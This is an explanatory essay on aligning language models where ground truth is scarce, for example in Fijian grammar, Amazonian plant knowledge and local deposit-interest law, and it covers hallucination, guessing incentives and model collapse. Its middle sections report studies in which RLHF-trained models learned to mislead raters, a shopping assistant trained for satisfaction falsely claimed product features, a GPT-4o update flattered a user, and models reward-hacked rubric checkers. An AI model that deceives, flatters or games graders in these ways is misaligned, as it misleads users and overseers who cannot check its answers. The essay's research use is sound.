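# Aligning AI models where ground truth is scarce: minority languages, folk knowledge and local law

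## What it means for the truth to be scarce

Ground truth is the correct answer to a question, or the record or judgement that people use to check one. Developers of language models need it to train a model and then to measure how often the model is right. It is usually easy to find for questions in English about widely discussed subjects, but often scarce in minority languages, folk knowledge and local law, where the written record is thin, few people can judge an answer, and machines produce some of the new text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, notes that current systems do worse in languages that are less common in their training data.

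### Three questions, and who could settle them

The Fijian sentence "Keitou sa kana na ika ka siwa e na mataka" is supposed to mean that we ate the fish caught in the morning, but its verb is wrong. *Kana* means to eat, without an object, and a speaker who names the food needs *kania*. Three of five mid-range models accepted the sentence in *M-GATE*, a test of grammar and translation across 30 languages (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026). The test relied on professional linguists, three for each language, to identify such errors. One linguist wrote each sentence and the other two reviewed it. A single objection was enough to reject a sentence, and about one in six was rejected.

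A botanist can identify a wild pepper shrub in the western Amazon, but not confirm what Secoya speakers use it for. Someone has to ask Secoya speakers who know the plant, or find a report by a person who did. *The forest of knowledge under global change* (Cámara-Leret, Roehrdanz and Bascompte, 2026) compiles 90,536 such reports from 700 works published between 1504 and 2023. In that literature, 74% of plant uses each belong to only one culture, so a neighbouring people often cannot confirm them. The reports also mix living practices with ones that may have died out, so a model could repeat a report accurately and still mislead someone about what people do today.

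The question from local law, how much interest a San Francisco landlord owes on a $1,000 deposit after a year, looks the easiest. The San Francisco Rent Board's *Security Deposits* page gives a rate of 4.2% from March 2026, which comes to $42. A year earlier the rate was 5.0%. Across the bay, the Berkeley Rent Board's *Security Deposit Interest & Calculator* gives a rate of 0.6% for December 2026, or $6. Each board publishes its city's rate, but the San Francisco board has no power over disputes, which generally go to small claims court.

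Checking the answers to other deposit questions takes a lawyer. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) asked chatbot models from late 2024 how long a Los Angeles landlord may keep a deposit. One correctly answered 21 days but cited subsection (g)(1) of the state code instead of (h)(1). (New state rules on deposits took effect in July 2024 and April 2025, so the citation may have been correct when the model learned it.) Two qualified lawyers caught errors like this by looking up the law behind each of 900 answers by hand. On a sample that both graded, their agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That counts as substantial, but they still sometimes disagreed about whether a summary was accurate, even with the statute in front of them.

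### Four kinds of scarcity

These cases are hard for different reasons, and a remedy for one can be useless or even harmful for another.

Sometimes truth is scarce because few records exist. English makes up about 41% of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web from which many developers take training text, while Fijian makes up about one page in a million. The number of speakers is a poor guide to the amount of text. Tagalog has roughly 80 million speakers but 0.01% of the pages. Researchers therefore call a language "low-resource" if it has little digital text, however many people speak it. Finding and digitising records can work very well. In *MameLoshnLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) assembled 915 million words of Yiddish, about 720 million of them from scanned books that ordinary web collections had missed. Scanning will not help where nobody wrote anything down,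 and half of the Indigenous groups of the Amazon do not appear in the plant literature.

A shortage of competent judges is a separate problem that more text does not solve. *The Annotation Scarcity Paradox in Low-Resource NLP Evaluation* (Marivate, 2026) argues that the capacity to build models has grown faster than the supply of people who can evaluate them. A major benchmark covers 64 of Africa's 2,144 languages, and a regional language model supports 20. Grading a model's advice for accuracy, safety and cultural fit takes more than the ability to read the language. It helps to train and pay evaluators, and to use their time on the test items that best separate good models from bad. But choosing those items requires an initial pool of human judgements, which the worst-served languages lack.

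Some truths are scarce because they are unwritten or because they change. The City of West Hollywood, which also requires interest on deposits, set the rate at zero for every year from 2012 to 2021, then at 1.7% for 2022, 5% for 2023 and 2024, and 4.3% for 2025. A model that learned from a decade of pages about the zero rate would have consistent evidence for an answer that is now wrong, and more pages from that decade would only reinforce the mistake. The answer needs a date, and the system needs to check the current notice when it receives the question. Oral knowledge also changes, as people adapt or abandon a practice, but there is no notice to check, so the only way to stay current is to keep asking the people who hold it.

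Finally, legitimate authorities may differ. Kurdish has two competing standards (Kurmanji and Sorani), two writing systems, and no single body that rules on usage. Burkert and colleagues left it out of their benchmark for this reason, and they concede that their criteria favour languages with institutional support. Hiring more Kurdish linguists would document the split in more detail without producing one right answer. A good answer names the standard it follows. Marivate argues more generally against forcing a single "ground truth" onto such questions and against averaging away disagreement between the people who label the data.

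Local differences can be mistaken for this kind of disagreement. Landlords in San Francisco and Berkeley owe interest at different rates, but the rates don't conflict because each applies only in its own city. A question about "the rate in California" is missing the name of the city. A system that averaged the two rates would answer 2.4%, which is wrong in both cities.

### How a language model learns, and where ground truth comes in

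Developers build a language model in stages, starting with pretraining on an enormous body of text. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, with data and code published for every stage. In pretraining, the correct prediction is whatever token comes next in the text, so a false sentence counts as much as a true one, and a machine's sentence as much as a person's, unless someone filtered it out beforehand.

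In fine-tuning, the next stage, the model imitates worked examples, each a request paired with a good reply. The ground truth comes from whoever wrote the reply. Good replies are expensive, so developers often have a model write them. Training data that a model produces, including machine translation, is called synthetic data. The Olmo 3 fine-tuning set, for instance, contains synthetic examples with long chains of reasoning. A program can check the result of a maths problem before anyone trains on it, but for a paragraph of Fijian, developers have to rely on the model that wrote it until a Fijian linguist reads it.

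Human feedback follows. Raters, the people whose judgements of model answers go into training or testing, see two replies to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices by giving every reply a score. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the formula that most of this work uses:

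P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

When two replies have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred; a reply that leads by two points has a chance of about 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters. The reward model therefore learns which reply raters like more, and the formula has no term for whether either one is true. If both replies contain the wrong Fijian verb, the rater's choice still produces a usable label.

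In the last step, the language model writes new replies and is trained to earn higher scores. Developers add a penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned version, because the model could otherwise exploit the reward model's weaknesses instead of improving. Some teams, including Olmo's, skip the separate reward model at the preference stage and train directly on the comparisons, but the truth still has to come from the people or systems that made those comparisons.

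### What alignment asks for

Liu and colleagues use "alignment" in the common technical sense, for the stage that brings human preferences into a model. Where ground truth is scarce, those preferences are a weak target because the raters may not know the answer either. A fuller definition covers accurate answers, honest uncertainty, and respect for the people whose knowledge or law is involved.

An answer can be specific and still admit uncertainty. The San Francisco Rent Board states its interest rate to a tenth of a percent, then warns that state law does not clearly define "normal wear and tear" and that the Board cannot help a tenant decide what counts. A tenant learns which part of the answer is firm and where to ask about the rest. A model that gave both parts in the same confident tone would be less useful, even if it guessed correctly.

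Respect can conflict with accuracy. A model might describe a plant remedy correctly even though the people who hold that knowledge never agreed to its publication. Marivate describes a growing number of licences and principles under which communities keep ownership of their language data and decide how others may use it. Raters who only compare two replies for quality cannot record that a community objects to both.

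### Where a program can check the result

In mathematics and programming, by contrast, a program can compare a final answer with the known one or run code against a set of tests. The result can serve directly as the reward, so no rater has to judge each attempt. The published Olmo scores show how unevenly models can improve. Between the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 Instruct and Olmo 3.1 Think, the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 49.2 to 96.2, while the score on PopQA, which asks for facts, many of them about obscure subjects, fell from 37.2 to 30.9. Much else changed between the two models, so the figures do not isolate the effect of automatic checking, but they show that a model can become far better at maths without recalling more facts.

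Ground truth can be scarce for only part of a question. Suppose a San Francisco landlord owes two years' interest on a $2,000 deposit, due in November 2026. A calculator can confirm that interest at 5.0% for one year and 4.2% for the other comes to $184, but not that those are the right rates.

According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of grading methods, training on automatic checks fails for the vast majority of real tasks because no program can verify the answer. One common substitute is a rubric, a list of criteria that a model judge (a language model used as a grader) applies one by one. For the deposit question, the rubric might require the rate, the year and the ordinance. This makes the grading more orderly, but someone still has to know the correct rate. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports that the checker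 used in training (any person, program or model that decides which outputs to keep) can reward replies that a stronger panel rejects under the same rubric.

### How an error comes back

Together, these problems can create a loop in which a model makes a mistake, someone publishes it, a later model learns it, and the checker misses it. The evidence for these steps comes from different studies and different languages.

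The best of more than 50 models scored 0.36 on the grammar items in *M-GATE*, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Linguists had picked those sentences to fool models, so the score is a poor guide to error rates in ordinary text. When models erred, they tended to accept bad sentences rather than reject good ones, which makes them poor proofreaders of their own writing.

Publishing text takes little effort. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite an estimate that machines had generated roughly 30% of the internet by 2025. They expect, from reasoning rather than measurement, that this share will rise faster in small languages, because almost anyone can generate text but authentic writing requires resources. In law and folk knowledge, a published source may be invented, and it can gain credibility each time someone cites it (citation laundering).

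Katz and colleagues examined the Yiddish portion of mC4, a widely used collection of web text, and found that only 42.2% of the pages were genuine Yiddish. At least 29.8% appeared to be machine-translated, and another 21.9% were Hebrew mislabelled as Yiddish. A developer who trusted the label would train on about seven machine-translated pages for every ten real ones. Over several rounds, this kind of training can make models lose rare words and facts, which is one form of model collapse. Jarvis and colleagues acknowledge, however, that models may stabilise if enough real text remains in the mix.

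Model judges often miss errors in minority languages. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compared model judges with native speakers of Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, on 100 texts. Their scores for grammar agreed moderately, with a correlation of 0.46, but for correctness of language the correlation was 0.16, too weak to distinguish from chance. The model judges rated GPT-2, a small model from 2019, slightly above the much larger YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B, while the native speakers rated YandexGPT far higher. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that researchers often skip human validation for such languages, so many would have missed this disagreement.

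Tests can also be machine-translated, like some of the text a model learns from. When Katz and colleagues built their Yiddish benchmark, nobody had written native tests of general language understanding, so they used three machine-translated ones, keeping only those whose structure had survived translation. A model that had learned from translated Yiddish on the web would then be tested on more of it.

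## Why models guess where facts are rare and raters cannot check

A model can make the first error in the loop even if it was never trained on another model's output. Pretraining leaves gaps in its knowledge, and later training stages often teach it to fill them with plausible guesses.

### Facts that appear once

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report that DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, all wrong, although the prompt requested an answer only if the date was known. They trace such errors to the statistics of pretraining. A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns that recur across millions of pages. Birthdays follow no such patterns, so a model can give one reliably only if that particular birthday was in its training data. Its error rate therefore depends on how often it is asked for facts that were missing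 from that data.

Alan Turing found a way to estimate how likely the next observation is to be new, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. Suppose a botanist has ten reports of plant uses. Five describe the same remedy, three describe another, and two each describe a use that no other report mentions. The Good-Turing estimate is that the next report has about a 20% chance of describing something new, because two of the ten reports are one of a kind. If the botanist set aside any one report, the other nine would already include its content unless it was one of those two, and the next report is in much the same position as the one set aside.

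The step from unseen facts to errors relies on calibration, meaning that a model's probabilities match how often things are true. A calibrated model produces statements about unseen facts roughly as often as they occur in real text, but it has no way to pick the right one. For a birthday, 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. Kalai and colleagues' proof uses a neat trick here: since the training data contain nothing about the missing answer, one can imagine someone drawing it at random after training has finished, and no training method could anticipate that draw. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full bound, which holds with 99% probability, is:

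error rate ≥ S − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

S is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, W is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples, and δ is a measure of miscalibration. The third term is larger for small collections, so the formal guarantee is weakest where records are fewest. With 90,536 examples, the number of plant-use reports in the Cámara-Leret compilation, the term is 0.34, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless more than a third of the examples contain a fact that appears only once. The reasoning behind the theorem still applies, and the Good-Turing estimate itself would still be accurate to about two percentage points.

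The theorem also assumes that training examples are independent draws, that they contain no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that users ask about facts in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Errors in the data should only make the model less accurate. The other assumptions are less reliable in the fields considered here. Last year's deposit rate is a decent clue to this year's, so a model can guess right more often than chance, or at least come closer. Websites also copy each other, so a remedy that one visitor wrote down and five sites repeated no longer counts as a fact seen once, even though only one person recorded it.

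Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their work, name town meeting notes as a likely source of facts that appear only once. Much local law starts in such documents. The researchers expect few errors on grammar, because it recurs. But a language that accounts for one in a million web pages may not repeat its less common verb forms often enough for a model to learn them, and those forms could then be as arbitrary to the model as a person's birthday.

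Invented references are harder to explain this way, because books and articles tend to be mentioned several times. Kalai and Vempala proved the first form of the bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) and found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors on facts seen more than once. The *Nature* paper suggests that a neural network may be worse than a database at storing titles.

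Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the rare-fact prediction by controlling how often each fact appeared. They trained very simple models that predict each item from the one before it on 10,000 film facts. As the share of facts seen only once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0 to about 50%. The second increase was smaller partly because miscalibration also rose, and the bound subtracts miscalibration. Small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, showed the same tendency when fine-tuned on invented biographies.

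Miao and Kearns also found a partial remedy. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut false statements by roughly 40% in one small model and left accuracy about where it had been before the repetition began. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition made things worse, but early repetition helped. The method steers a model toward facts it has already learned well. Miao and Kearns warn that the model may then favour the repeated facts in free writing, which is a drawback if the rare facts are the ones worth keeping.

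### Tests that reward a guess

A pretrained model has to produce something, but a finished model could say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that finished models often guess instead because developers select them by tests that give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention.

Suppose a model is 30% sure of Berkeley's deposit rate, and a correct answer scores 1 point while a wrong answer or an abstention scores 0. Guessing then scores 0.3 points on average, which is better than abstaining. If a wrong answer instead loses 3 points, guessing scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 on average, and abstaining is better. In general, if a wrong answer loses L points, guessing is better only when the model's confidence is above L/(1 + L).

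| Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score of a guess at 30% confidence | Guessing pays above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0% |
| 1 | −0.4 | 50% |
| 3 | −1.8 | 75% |
| 9 | −6.0 | 90% |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to score replies to real user requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Its scoring instructions suggest that "I don't know" could earn less than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

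Penalizing wrong answers can change which model scores higher. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, while its GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but if a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, GPT-5-mini scores about −5 points per hundred questions and o4-mini about −56.

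Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can adjust to the stakes. In February 2026 they tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models generally abstained more as the stakes rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so always answering "I don't know" would have scored higher. Newer models have since replaced these four and may do better.

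Choosing the penalty for a wrong answer means judging how much harm the answer could do. A wrong guess at an acronym does little harm, while a wrong deadline for a tenant's appeal may lose the tenant the case. Applying any penalty also requires someone to identify the wrong answers, and a Fijian or Secoya test may have nobody available to do that.

### Raters who cannot check

Human feedback can encourage guessing even if no test does. Suppose 100 raters compare a correct but cautious reply with a confident wrong one. Ten know the answer and choose correctly. Of the other 90, 70% prefer the confident reply. The wrong reply wins by 63 votes to 37, and a reward model that fits those votes will score it about 0.5 points higher. Recruiting a thousand more raters of the same kind would make the estimate of their preference more precise but would not correct it. For the correct reply to win, at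 least 29 of the 100 raters would have to know the answer.

The language model is then trained to raise that score, which rewards it for whatever persuades a rater who cannot check, such as detail, fluency or an official-looking citation. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that people can tell an answer that only looks sourced from one that is sourced only by checking, which takes a lot of work.

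The best-known experiment on this is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), where RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained two models of about 7 billion parameters, one to answer questions about long stories and one to write programs. For the stories they used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar answers and one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare replies. The program-writing model was rewarded when its programs passed two simple tests. Then 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each story answer, and 10 engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program.

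People approved more of the models' output after training, but it was barely more often correct. For stories, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the second. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote code that was harder to read.

These figures need a large caveat. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the original study's code and found that the reward models for the story task were never given the story. The code also cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable for the language model. When they supplied the full text, switched to a newer model and made some smaller fixes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and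 higher reward no longer came at the expense of accuracy. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study.

The missing text left both the model and its grader without the facts, so the flawed experiment is almost as informative as the intended one for fields where truth is scarce. However, when Chandna and colleagues reintroduced the flaw with the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall as the reward rose. The missing facts kept the model from learning to answer correctly but did not reliably teach it to mislead.

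*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied shopping assistants in a simulated market where customers could see only the price. In some cases the assistant had no information about the feature the customer wanted. Before training for customer satisfaction, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model claimed in 20.9% of those cases that the product had the feature. After training, it did so in 84.5%, and the share of replies that left the matter open fell from 62.3% to 9.7%. When the assistant knew the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%, but training raised the odds of claiming the feature more when the assistant did not know. The model's internal probabilities still carried information about the truth, so training had made it less inclined to report that information rather than more confused.

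The model was small and was trained directly for immediate satisfaction, so the size of the effect may not carry over to commercial systems, but at least one has shown an effect in the same direction. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model praised a user who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet. Chandna and colleagues blame such failures in released products on feedback from ordinary users, which they distinguish from the ratings of hired annotators. A developer who cannot find annotators for a small language may have only users to rely on, and a user who asks about a deposit rate usually doesn't know it.

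### Preferences borrowed from English

Most of the comparisons used to train reward models come from a few languages. *mR3* (2025), a project to build multilingual reward models, describes a Chatbot Arena collection of about 140,000 comparisons in 126 languages. English accounts for 52%, Polish for 10%, Russian for 7% and Chinese for 5%. The other 122 languages make up about a quarter, an average of about 300 comparisons each. HelpSteer3, another source for the project, has about 40,000 human judgements but covers only 13 languages.

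*Relic* (2025), a paper on Indian languages, notes that nearly all open reward models were trained on preferences in high-resource languages and can give inaccurate rewards in other languages. Collecting enough new comparisons is impractical, so the paper's method puts a few examples into the reward model's prompt, which reduces the number of judgements needed.

A developer may try to save money by translating both replies in an English comparison and keeping the label that records which one people preferred. Suppose the preferred reply contains the sentence about eating the fish caught in the morning, and the translation program writes *kana* where Fijian needs *kania*. The label still marks that reply as better, so training on it pushes the reward model towards the wrong verb. Translated comparisons also reflect the interests and ignorance of the English raters, who never had to choose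 between two accounts of a Secoya remedy.

The tests for reward models have a similar weakness. M-RewardBench, a common benchmark, translates prompts and replies into 23 languages and checks whether a reward model still picks the better reply. *CroCo* (2026) used it to choose reward models and found that recent ones did well. This is good evidence that those models can judge translated replies in the 23 languages, but much weaker evidence that they can judge replies to questions native speakers would ask, or replies in other languages.

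How developers assemble multilingual comparisons also matters. In one experiment, *CroCo* paired replies in different languages and varied the language of the prompt. Results were best when the prompt was in the same language as the preferred reply. Matching it to the rejected reply instead lowered scores in six of seven languages, with the largest drop, 4.7 points, in French. French is well resourced, and its speakers can notice and fix such a drop.

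### Teaching a model to abstain

If a model has an internal signal that it may be wrong, developers can train it to act on that signal. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes two existing methods. In R-Tuning, developers check a model's answers to a set of questions, then fine-tune it to add "I am sure" where it was right and "I am unsure" where it was wrong. TruthRL gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable amount for abstaining. If the reward for abstaining is 0, answering has the higher expected reward when the model's confidence is above 50%. If it is 0.5, that threshold rises to 75%.

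A model that can abstain gives fewer correct answers. When instructed to make its best guess at every SimpleQA question, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. When allowed to abstain, it got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. Abstaining therefore lost about 6 correct answers per hundred questions and avoided about 56 wrong ones, which is a good trade for most purposes. Even when it could abstain, more than half of the answers it gave were wrong.

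Another approach is to ask a model the same question twice and have it abstain if the answers differ. In Kalai and colleagues' test, this lowered GPT-5's correct answers from 49% to 42% and its wrong answers from about 44% to 14%. This catches random guesses but not consistent errors. A model that learned West Hollywood's zero interest rate from ten years of web pages would probably answer zero both times.

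Abstention also hurts some users more than others. A model that can answer fewer questions correctly in Fijian than in English will probably refuse more Fijian questions at the same confidence threshold. Refusing would be more honest than guessing, but no more useful to the people who already have the fewest alternatives. Partial answers would help. A model that can't reliably give this year's rate in Berkeley can still refer the user to the city's Rent Board, which publishes it, but right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for that answer.

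A model's confidence can be accurate on average but far too high on rare facts. Suppose a model reports 80% confidence on each of 1,000 questions. It gets 765 of 900 common ones right (85%) and 35 of 100 rare ones (35%). Its overall accuracy is 80%, so it looks perfectly calibrated, but its confidence on the rare facts is more than double its accuracy. Training can also make confidence less reliable. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning.

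Teaching a model when to abstain requires questions with known answers. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), which trains models to abstain depending on how serious an error would be, assumes that every question has a verifiable answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compares such training with a simpler filter that withholds low-confidence answers, using two large collections of English questions, TriviaQA and NQ-Open. A confidence threshold set on English trivia may be too lenient or too strict for Fijian grammar. To check, a developer would need a few hundred Fijian questions, including some about rare words and forms, and linguists to settle the answers.

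## How rare words and facts disappear across generations

A model can sometimes reproduce a fact that appears only once in its training text. A later model trained on the first model's output can learn that fact only if the output happens to include it. Each round of learning from text and then producing text for the next model is called a generation. Over several generations, chance alone can remove much of the tail, meaning the rare words, facts and usages in the data.

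### How chance removes a rare word

Suppose a Fijian verb form makes up a fraction p of the words in a collection, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes n words of new text. Each word has a chance of 1 − p of being something else. If the words are independent, the chance that the form appears nowhere in the new text is:

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

With p = 0.001 and n = 2,000, the form should appear twice on average, but it has a 13.5% chance of not appearing at all. With n = 2,000,000, it should appear 2,000 times, and the chance of missing it is practically zero. The chance of missing a form depends on np, the expected number of appearances, so a form that is a thousand times rarer has the same 13.5% chance of being missed in the larger text.

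*Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) shows that repeated rounds of training on model output follow the Wright-Fisher model from population genetics, which describes how rare gene variants vanish from small populations even when they do no harm. On average, a rare form's frequency stays the same from one generation to the next, because chance increases and decreases balance out. But if each model trains only on its predecessor's output, a form missing from one generation's text never returns, so the losses add up. The table shows the chance that a form has disappeared, assuming every generation produces the same amount of text.

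| Expected appearances at the start | Gone after 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 2 | 14% | 54% | 71% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 21% | 42% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |

The top row applies to facts that appear once. If a model learned all 90,536 plant-use reports in the Cámara-Leret compilation perfectly and then wrote 90,536 new ones in the same proportions, it would still leave out about 37% of the uses that only one report mentioned.

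Riis's calculation applies to models that only count words. A neural network can rebuild a regular verb form from the pattern it follows, but it can't rebuild a Secoya remedy this way.

A language model's predictions depend on context, so the relevant sample size is the number of times a particular context occurs, which can be small even in a large collection. A phrase that occurs 20 times in two million words gives the next model only 20 examples of what follows it. Riis illustrated this with the fiction of Arthur Conan Doyle, using a model that picks each word from the two before it. Over ten generations of 120,000 words each, rare word combinations vanished and the model increasingly had to fall back on shorter contexts. It continued to produce text, but its sentences became more generic.

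The calculation is also optimistic, because models rarely reproduce frequencies exactly. Developers often generate text at a low "temperature", which makes likely words even more likely. If a model gives one word a 99% chance and a rarer alternative 1%, a temperature of 0.3 cuts the alternative's chance to about one in 4.5 million. A milder distortion can also undo the benefit of a large n. Suppose each generation halves the frequency of the form with p = 0.001. After ten generations, two million words would contain it about twice instead of 2,000 times, and it would again have about a 14% chance of disappearing in the next round.

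### Why averages hide the loss

A developer who monitors overall diversity might not notice these losses. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies the choice of the next word in a fixed context. One measure of diversity is the chance that two randomly drawn words differ. The researchers proved that when each model trains only on n examples from the previous one, this measure is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/n each generation. With n = 2,000, diversity falls by only 0.5% in ten generations, but a word expected to appear twice in the first 2,000 examples has a 71% chance of vanishing.

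Numbers drawn from a bell curve behave similarly. Suppose each generation estimates the mean and variance of n numbers, then draws n new numbers from a curve with those values. The uncorrected estimate of variance averages the squared distances from the sample's own mean. These distances are smaller overall than those from the true mean, so the estimate is too small on average, and the expected variance is multiplied by (n − 1)/n each generation. After ten generations, about 35% of the original variance is expected to remain if n = 10, and about 99% if n = 1,000.

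Statisticians usually correct for this by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. The expected variance then stays constant, but the variance in almost every chain of models still shrinks to zero. A few chains with enormous variance keep the average from falling. A simpler example is a number that starts at 1 and is equally likely to halve or grow by half in each round. Its average stays at 1, but after 100 rounds a typical result, with 50 halvings and 50 increases, is about 0.0000006.

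*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) therefore defines collapse by what happens in a single chain, because developers train one series of models and cannot average over thousands. *Context Collapse* (2026) also argues that results about individual chains are more informative than averages. This seems right for a small language. If a word disappears from the only Fijian model anyone builds, it doesn't help users that the word would have become more common in some other chain.

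### Replacing old text or adding to it

So far in this section, each model has trained only on its predecessor's output, a setup researchers call replacement. Early experiments used it, including those of Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who introduced the term "model collapse" in 2023. But older text still exists after machine-written text is published. In a setup called accumulation, developers keep all the earlier text and add each new batch to it.

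Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two for linear regression. Each model estimates how d inputs determine an output from T examples. It then produces new outputs for the same inputs, with random noise of variance σ², and passes them on. The first model's expected error is σ²d/(T − d − 1). Under replacement, the error after k generations is k times as large, a result that Dohmatob and colleagues had already proved. Under accumulation, the multiplier is:

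1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k² < π²/6 ≈ 1.64

Under replacement, every generation adds its full noise to the errors it inherits. The k-th batch makes up only 1/k of the training data under accumulation, so its noise shifts the estimate only 1/k as far and adds only 1/k² as much squared error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered having developers discard the old data but generate a larger synthetic batch each time, which slows the growth in error but doesn't stop it.

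| Error as a multiple of the first model's | After 10 generations | After 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 10 | 100 |
| Growing amounts of purely synthetic data | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Accumulation | 1.55 | 1.63 |

A ceiling of 1.64 times the first error is reassuring only if the first error is small. With 100 inputs and 1,000 examples, the first error is 0.11σ² and the ceiling is 0.18σ². With the same 100 inputs but only 150 examples, the first error is 2.0σ² and the ceiling is 3.4σ². The proof also assumes that the noise averages to zero, and accumulating data does not remove a bias that every model shares.

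The same researchers pretrained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. When each generation's output replaced the earlier training data, the error on held-out stories rose with each generation, and by the eighth generation one model was writing non-words such as "possibilitant". The error rose faster at a lower sampling temperature, as one would expect if lower temperature makes rare outputs rarer. When the output was added to the earlier data instead, the error stayed level or fell. The experiment is weak evidence about rare vocabulary, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories at a kindergarten reading level.

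Their experiment with photographs of faces is more worrying. As training data accumulated across generations, the image models continued to vary major features such as gender, but apparently stopped producing details such as glasses and accessories. The average error rose slowly. Like the glasses, a Secoya remedy could disappear from a model's output without much effect on the model's overall score.

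*Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) found the same contrast between replacement and accumulation in other settings, including repeated fine-tuning of Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. It also proved that under accumulation, the expected variance of a bell curve settles at a fixed share of its original value, which is 84% with ten new numbers per generation and 98% with 100.

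Developers may be unable to train on all the data that accumulates, so Kazdan and colleagues tested a third approach, in which each model trains on a fixed amount of data drawn from the growing pool. Across five kinds of task, error was higher than under full accumulation but lower than under replacement, and it usually levelled off.

With this approach, a particular model's training data can still lack a rare word. Suppose the word appears twice in 2,000 words of real text and the models never produce it. After nine synthetic batches of the same size, the pool contains 20,000 words. A random sample of 2,000 has a 90% chance of leaving out each appearance, so it has an 81% chance of missing the word altogether. The word stays in the pool, however, so a later sample can include it. A developer could also sample the real text more heavily, if anyone has recorded which text is real.

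### How much real text is enough

Kazdan and colleagues varied the amounts of real and synthetic data used to fine-tune a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding about 1,000 synthetic ones lowered the error on real data. With more real examples, adding synthetic data almost always made the model worse, and some purely real datasets beat mixtures that contained ten times as much real data. Both the number of real examples and their share of the total mattered.

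This is partly good news for small languages, which may have only 1,024 good examples. But the examples were English instructions and replies, the model already knew English well, and the researchers measured average error. A few synthetic examples might make a Fijian model more fluent without teaching it any rare forms.

Seddik and colleagues studied how much synthetic text a model can train on while staying close to the first generation, which learned from real text alone. Their guarantee covers only a tiny amount, which grows with the logarithm of the amount of real data. This is a cautious bound rather than a prediction, and in their test with a small model trained on Shakespeare, mixing in real text kept later generations stable. Training on output from several recent models instead of just the latest one delayed total collapse, the point at which only one possible word remains, but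 did not prevent it.

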